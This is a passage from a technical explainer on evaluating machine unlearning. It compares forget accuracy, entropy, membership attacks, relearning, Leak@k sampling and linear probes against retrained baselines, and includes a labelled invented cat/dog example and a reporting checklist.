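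The problem is worst for methods with no randomness of their own. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) gives the same result every time it starts from the same model, so repeating it shows no spread. Across separately trained models, however, its forget accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points once Lanyon and colleagues had corrected an error in the published code. The uncorrected version varied by less than a point. Lanyon and colleagues kept the old settings, which may not suit the corrected code, but two papers that both report "SSD" could clearly disagree because they ran different versions of the code.

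Unlearning experiments on language models also need to be repeated with different random seeds. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) ran its experiments on a small language model with four seeds. The probabilities of the text to be forgotten were close across seeds for the first few unlearning steps, then moved further and further apart.

### An attack that could not detect the original training

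*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) removes whole categories from image generators. It trains on the retained images while pushing the gradients for retained and forgotten images towards a right angle, so that learning from one group doesn't reinforce the other. Mandal and Gottwald removed the digit 1 and male faces from two variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress images into a short list of numbers and reconstruct them. They also made a larger generator, a diffusion transformer, produce labradors when asked for golden retrievers. The models largely stopped generating the removed categories. The share of male faces, for example, fell from about 29% to below the 2% threshold.

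They then tested whether a lower loss could distinguish the removed category's training images from its validation images.

| Removed category | AUC, original model | AUC, after UNO |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| Male faces | 0.502 | 0.503 |
| Golden retrievers | 0.544 | 0.544 |

The attack was already close to guessing on the original models, which had trained on these images, so it had detected no trace that unlearning could remove. The retriever result is especially imprecise because there were only 50 validation images, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.66. Mandal and Gottwald reasonably conclude that unlearning did not increase the privacy risk under this attack, but we cannot tell from the same figures whether it removed anything.

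A second version of the test treated retained images as members and forgotten ones as non-members. It relies on members having a lower loss. In the VAEs, the retained and forgotten categories had very different losses even in the original model, which had trained on both, so an attack would have detected the difference between categories rather than membership. Mandal and Gottwald therefore ran this version only on the diffusion transformer, where losses were more balanced. The AUC was about 0.53 for every unlearned model.

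Relearning was more informative than the membership test. Mandal and Gottwald trained each VAE on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps and compared how far the removed category returned with how far it appeared in a retrained model. After UNO, the digit 1 came back only 27% as much as in the retrained model, while male faces came back 136% as much, which shows that the model had kept a trace of the faces. Each figure comes from one run and 128 generated images, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, relearning gave opposite results for digits and faces, where the membership test had given the same result for both. The digit result is less clearly a success than Mandal and Gottwald suggest, since a model that resists relearning far more than a retrained one has not matched it either.

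### Matching the pattern

If a disagreement survives these checks, its pattern usually narrows down the cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy as after retraining, entropy too high | The method aims for an even spread, or stopped halfway to a wrong label | Measure entropy on unseen examples, to rule out a general flattening |
| Forget accuracy low, entropy low, true-label probability near zero | The model gives confident wrong answers | Compare its wrong labels with the retrained model's |
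| Forget accuracy high, all signals as after retraining | There was little to forget, or errors cancel in the averages | Check whether the original model matches too, then test the most memorised examples |
| Attack on the whole set at chance, single examples exposed | Some examples are over-forgotten and others under-forgotten | Run a per-example attack and report its hits at a low false-positive rate |
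| Greedy answer gone, answer probability high | The method suppressed the answer | Sample many answers and compare with the retrained model |
| All outputs as after retraining, but the model relearns too fast | The method changed mainly the last layer | Test the internal representations |

Confident wrong answers are a sign of over-forgetting when the removed photographs are a random sample. But they may be the correct result of unlearning when a whole class has been removed. For example, classifiers retrained without any cars labeled cars as trucks.

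High accuracy on the forgotten examples may need no repair if the unlearned model's signals match the retrained model's. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that some examples have little influence on the model's predictions, either on those examples or on any others, so removing their influence should leave the model unchanged. An evaluator can recognise this case by checking whether the original model's signals also match the retrained model's. If they do, the unlearned model's match is not evidence that the unlearning method worked.

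For single exposed examples, U-LiRA and RULI are the thorough tests, but *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* uses a cheaper score that needs only four reference models trained without the forget set:

$$s(x) = \ln \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the true-label probability from the unlearned model and $p_i$ is the one from reference model $i$. In the earlier example, the easy cat photographs had a probability of 0.73 where retraining gives 0.95, so $s$ is −0.26. The hard ones had the reverse, so $s$ is +0.26. An attack has to test for both large positive and large negative values, since a single cut-off would miss half of them. Four reference models are too few to show how much the output for one photograph normally varies.

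The pattern with language models needs a retrained baseline as much as the others do. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled 200 answers to each forgotten TOFU question and estimated how often at least one of $k$ answers would contain the correct one. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate for that question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 out of 200 answers are correct, a user who asks 64 times has a 54% chance of getting at least one correct answer. The table gives averages over the questions. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE is the paper's own method, which repeatedly samples the model and adds leaking answers to the forget set.

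| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 64% | 89% |
| Retrained | 17% | 38% | 62% |
| NPO | 21% | 48% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 31% | 55% |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to forget. But the retrained model never trained on these invented authors and still answered 62% of the questions correctly within 128 attempts, presumably by guessing. On a news question about which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, their retrained model gave the correct "669" in one of 64 attempts. Only NPO's excess over the retrained model, 13 points at 128 attempts, is evidence that a trace of the data remains. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model, and RULE leaks far less. RULE's result is excellent if the aim is to keep the answer from users, but a sign of over-forgetting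 if the aim is to match retraining.

Sampling settings can hide the leak. The common top-p setting limits each choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. When $p$ was 0.2, extra attempts on TOFU revealed hardly anything more, even at a high temperature.

### When every output signal agrees and is wrong

A classifier's last layer multiplies the network's internal activations, $h$, by a table of weights, $W$. Some changes to the activations have no effect on the result. If $Wz = 0$, then

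$$W(h+z) = Wh$$

*Erased, but Not Gone* proves that two models can give identical outputs on all the data and still represent the forget set differently, so no measure of confidence, entropy or membership computed from those outputs could distinguish the models.

Something close to this is easy to produce. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) describes head distillation, which trains only the last layer to copy the original model's outputs with the removed class masked out. On CIFAR-10, the method did very well on a membership attack and on divergence from a retrained model's outputs, although the earlier layers were unchanged. Its target resembles the rescaled outputs of a simple filter, so the nearest-class test described earlier might have detected it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* found the same weakness in established methods. Restricting random relabelling,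 SalUn or SCRUB to the last layer still reduced accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero and kept accuracy on the other classes at about 93%.

A linear probe can show what the earlier layers still encode. The evaluator freezes those layers, trains a new last layer on all the data with the original labels, and measures the model's accuracy on the removed class. Both papers did this with ResNet-18 and one CIFAR-10 class removed. Each unlearned model in the table had a forget accuracy of zero before the probe.

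| Model | Probe accuracy, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* | Probe accuracy, *Erased, but Not Gone* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 46.0% |
| Random relabelling (Amnesiac in the second paper) | 92.5% | 74.7% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | – |
| SSD | – | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | – | 83.4% |

POUR-P is designed to change representations as well as outputs, but its probe result is the furthest above retraining in the second column.

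As in the relearning tests, what the retrained models had learned from other classes was enough to identify much of the removed class. For this reason, *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a probe's accuracy is not enough by itself. Probe accuracy was clearly higher after random relabelling than after retraining in both papers, and almost no higher after SCRUB. The two retraining baselines differ by 32 points, probably because the papers trained and tested their probes differently, so an evaluator can't reuse a baseline from another paper.

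On CIFAR-100, comparing with a retrained model changes the conclusion. With one class removed, the probe was right 85.2% of the time on the retrained model, 79.0% after random relabelling and 75.0% on the original. The relabelled model's score is therefore no evidence that the deleted data still influences it. With ten classes removed, however, the probe was more accurate after random relabelling (72.1%) than after retraining (60.9%). *An Illusion of Unlearning?* also proposes methods that push probe accuracy below the retrained model's, in one case to 31% on CIFAR-10. That may suit a developer who wants a class to be hard to recover, but it counts as over-forgetting for a deletion request.

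Dehghani and colleagues object that a probe is trained on labelled images of the removed class, so it may learn the class from those images instead of detecting information left in the model. Their own test uses no images, but it also needs a baseline, because it recovered 47% accuracy on removed CIFAR-100 classes from models retrained without those classes.

*Erased, but Not Gone* also compared the models' activations directly, using a similarity score that equals 1 for a perfect match. Ten retrained models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84 with one another on the removed class. SCRUB scored 0.52, lower than the original model's 0.58, although its probe result had been nearly perfect. A low score doesn't prove that knowledge remains. UNSIR, for example, scored 0.02 because it had ruined the model, whose accuracy on retained images was 28%. The paper also treats a score within the retrained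 models' range as only a failure to detect a difference.

These results are weaker evidence against output tests than the paper suggests. It counts a lower membership score as better, so it credits Amnesiac and SSD, at 4.2% and 4.9%, with strong forgetting at the output. The retrained model scored 26.3%. Comparing their outputs with the retrained model's would have shown a problem before anyone ran a probe. The internal tests also sometimes disagree with each other. After further training on five images of the removed class, SSD regained 90% accuracy on that class within 25 to 35 passes. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, and they needed 44 to 48 passes. Amnesiac never reached it, despite its high probe accuracy.

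Using more than one internal test is therefore safer. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) adds a test that averages the activations of only a few images and counts how many other images of the class lie closest to that average. All these tests suit the removal of whole classes. If the removed photographs are a random sample of cats, the retrained model should recognise cats too, so finding "cat" in the activations is not evidence that unlearning failed.

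### An invented case

This example and its numbers are invented. A classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and a customer asks the developer to remove 1,000 cat photographs. The developer unlearns them and compares the result with a retrained model, using 1,000 unseen cat photographs from the same source. Each row covers 200 photographs with similar outputs, and each entry is the probability of "cat".

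| Photographs | Original | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, group 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Forgotten, group 2 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Forgotten, group 3 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Forgotten, group 4 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Forgotten, group 5 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Unseen, group 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Unseen, group 2 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Unseen, group 3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
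| Unseen, group 4 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Unseen, group 5 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The usual measures follow from these figures. The AUC uses the probability of "cat" as its signal and counts ties as half.

| Measure | Original | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean entropy, forgotten | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Mean entropy, unseen | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
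| AUC | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The developer's team disagrees. One engineer points to forget accuracy, which exactly matches the retrained model's. Another finds the AUC of 0.20 even more encouraging, because they think a lower AUC means less exposure. A third is worried about the entropy.

Three checks show that the disagreement is real. The original model's AUC is close to 1, so the score runs in the right direction. The retrained model's AUC of 0.50 suggests that the unseen photographs are a fair match. When the developer repeats the experiment from five separately trained original models, the unlearned model's AUC stays between 0.17 and 0.23.

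Accuracy matches that of retraining but entropy is too high, which is the first pattern in the diagnostic table. Entropy on unseen photographs is normal, so the method hasn't flattened the outputs in general. The developer then runs the method for longer, and the probability of "cat" on the forgotten photographs drops to 0.03. The method was evidently training towards "dog" and had stopped halfway.

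The first four forgotten groups have probabilities 0.20 to 0.30 lower than on the retrained model, and the fifth is 0.15 higher, so the model has over-forgotten most photographs and under-forgotten the hardest ones. An attacker who flags every photograph with a probability between 0.40 and 0.75 catches all the forgotten ones and no unseen ones, whereas the best single cut-off on the original model was right 90% of the time. Unlearning has made the photographs easier to identify, so the developer should reject the unlearned model without needing a probe.

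### Which signal should decide

When measures disagree about privacy, the results of a per-example attack should take precedence over forget accuracy and a good average. The attack should compare forgotten examples with unseen ones and include the most memorised examples, and its success should be measured by the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. It should do no better on the unlearned model than on a retrained one.

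If the aim is to remove the data's influence, the evaluator should compare the model's outputs on each example with those of several retrained models. For whole classes, the evaluator should also compare the models on internal tests. If the unlearned model scores clearly higher than the retrained models on a probe or a relearning test, that result should outweigh matching outputs, because it shows that something remains in the model that can't be seen in its outputs. *Erased, but Not Gone* presents its internal comparison as a diagnostic tool and doesn't claim that every kind of unlearning has to pass it.

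A developer who wants to suppress an answer needs to measure how often it leaks over repeated samples, at the settings and number of attempts available to users. A model retrained without the forget set is a useful comparison but not the target, because it might still guess the answer, and even a lucky guess may be unacceptable if the answer is dangerous. The test also has to go beyond the forget set, because a model that refuses the exact questions in it but answers a paraphrase has failed. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* reserves "unlearning" for removing a behaviour in general, and notes that nobody can list every instance of it in advance. Membership scores are little help in judging whether an answer has been suppressed.

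### What to report

A reader can check the diagnosis only if the report on an unlearned model contains at least the following:

- the purpose of the unlearning and the target for each score, chosen before the results were known
- the size and source of the forget, retain and unseen sets, and how the evaluator searched for duplicates
- the formula for each signal, and whether a higher value means more or less forgetting
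- results for the original, unlearned and retrained models side by side, on all three data sets
- the number of separately trained models and of unlearning runs on each, with the spread of the results
- how the attack works, how well it detects the forget set in the original model, and its true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate
- the distribution of the results over single examples, or at least the worst few per cent
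- for language models, the sampling settings and the number of answers per question
- for any claim that the data's influence is gone, a test of whether the model relearns the data faster than a retrained one, and for whole classes a probe with its retrained baseline
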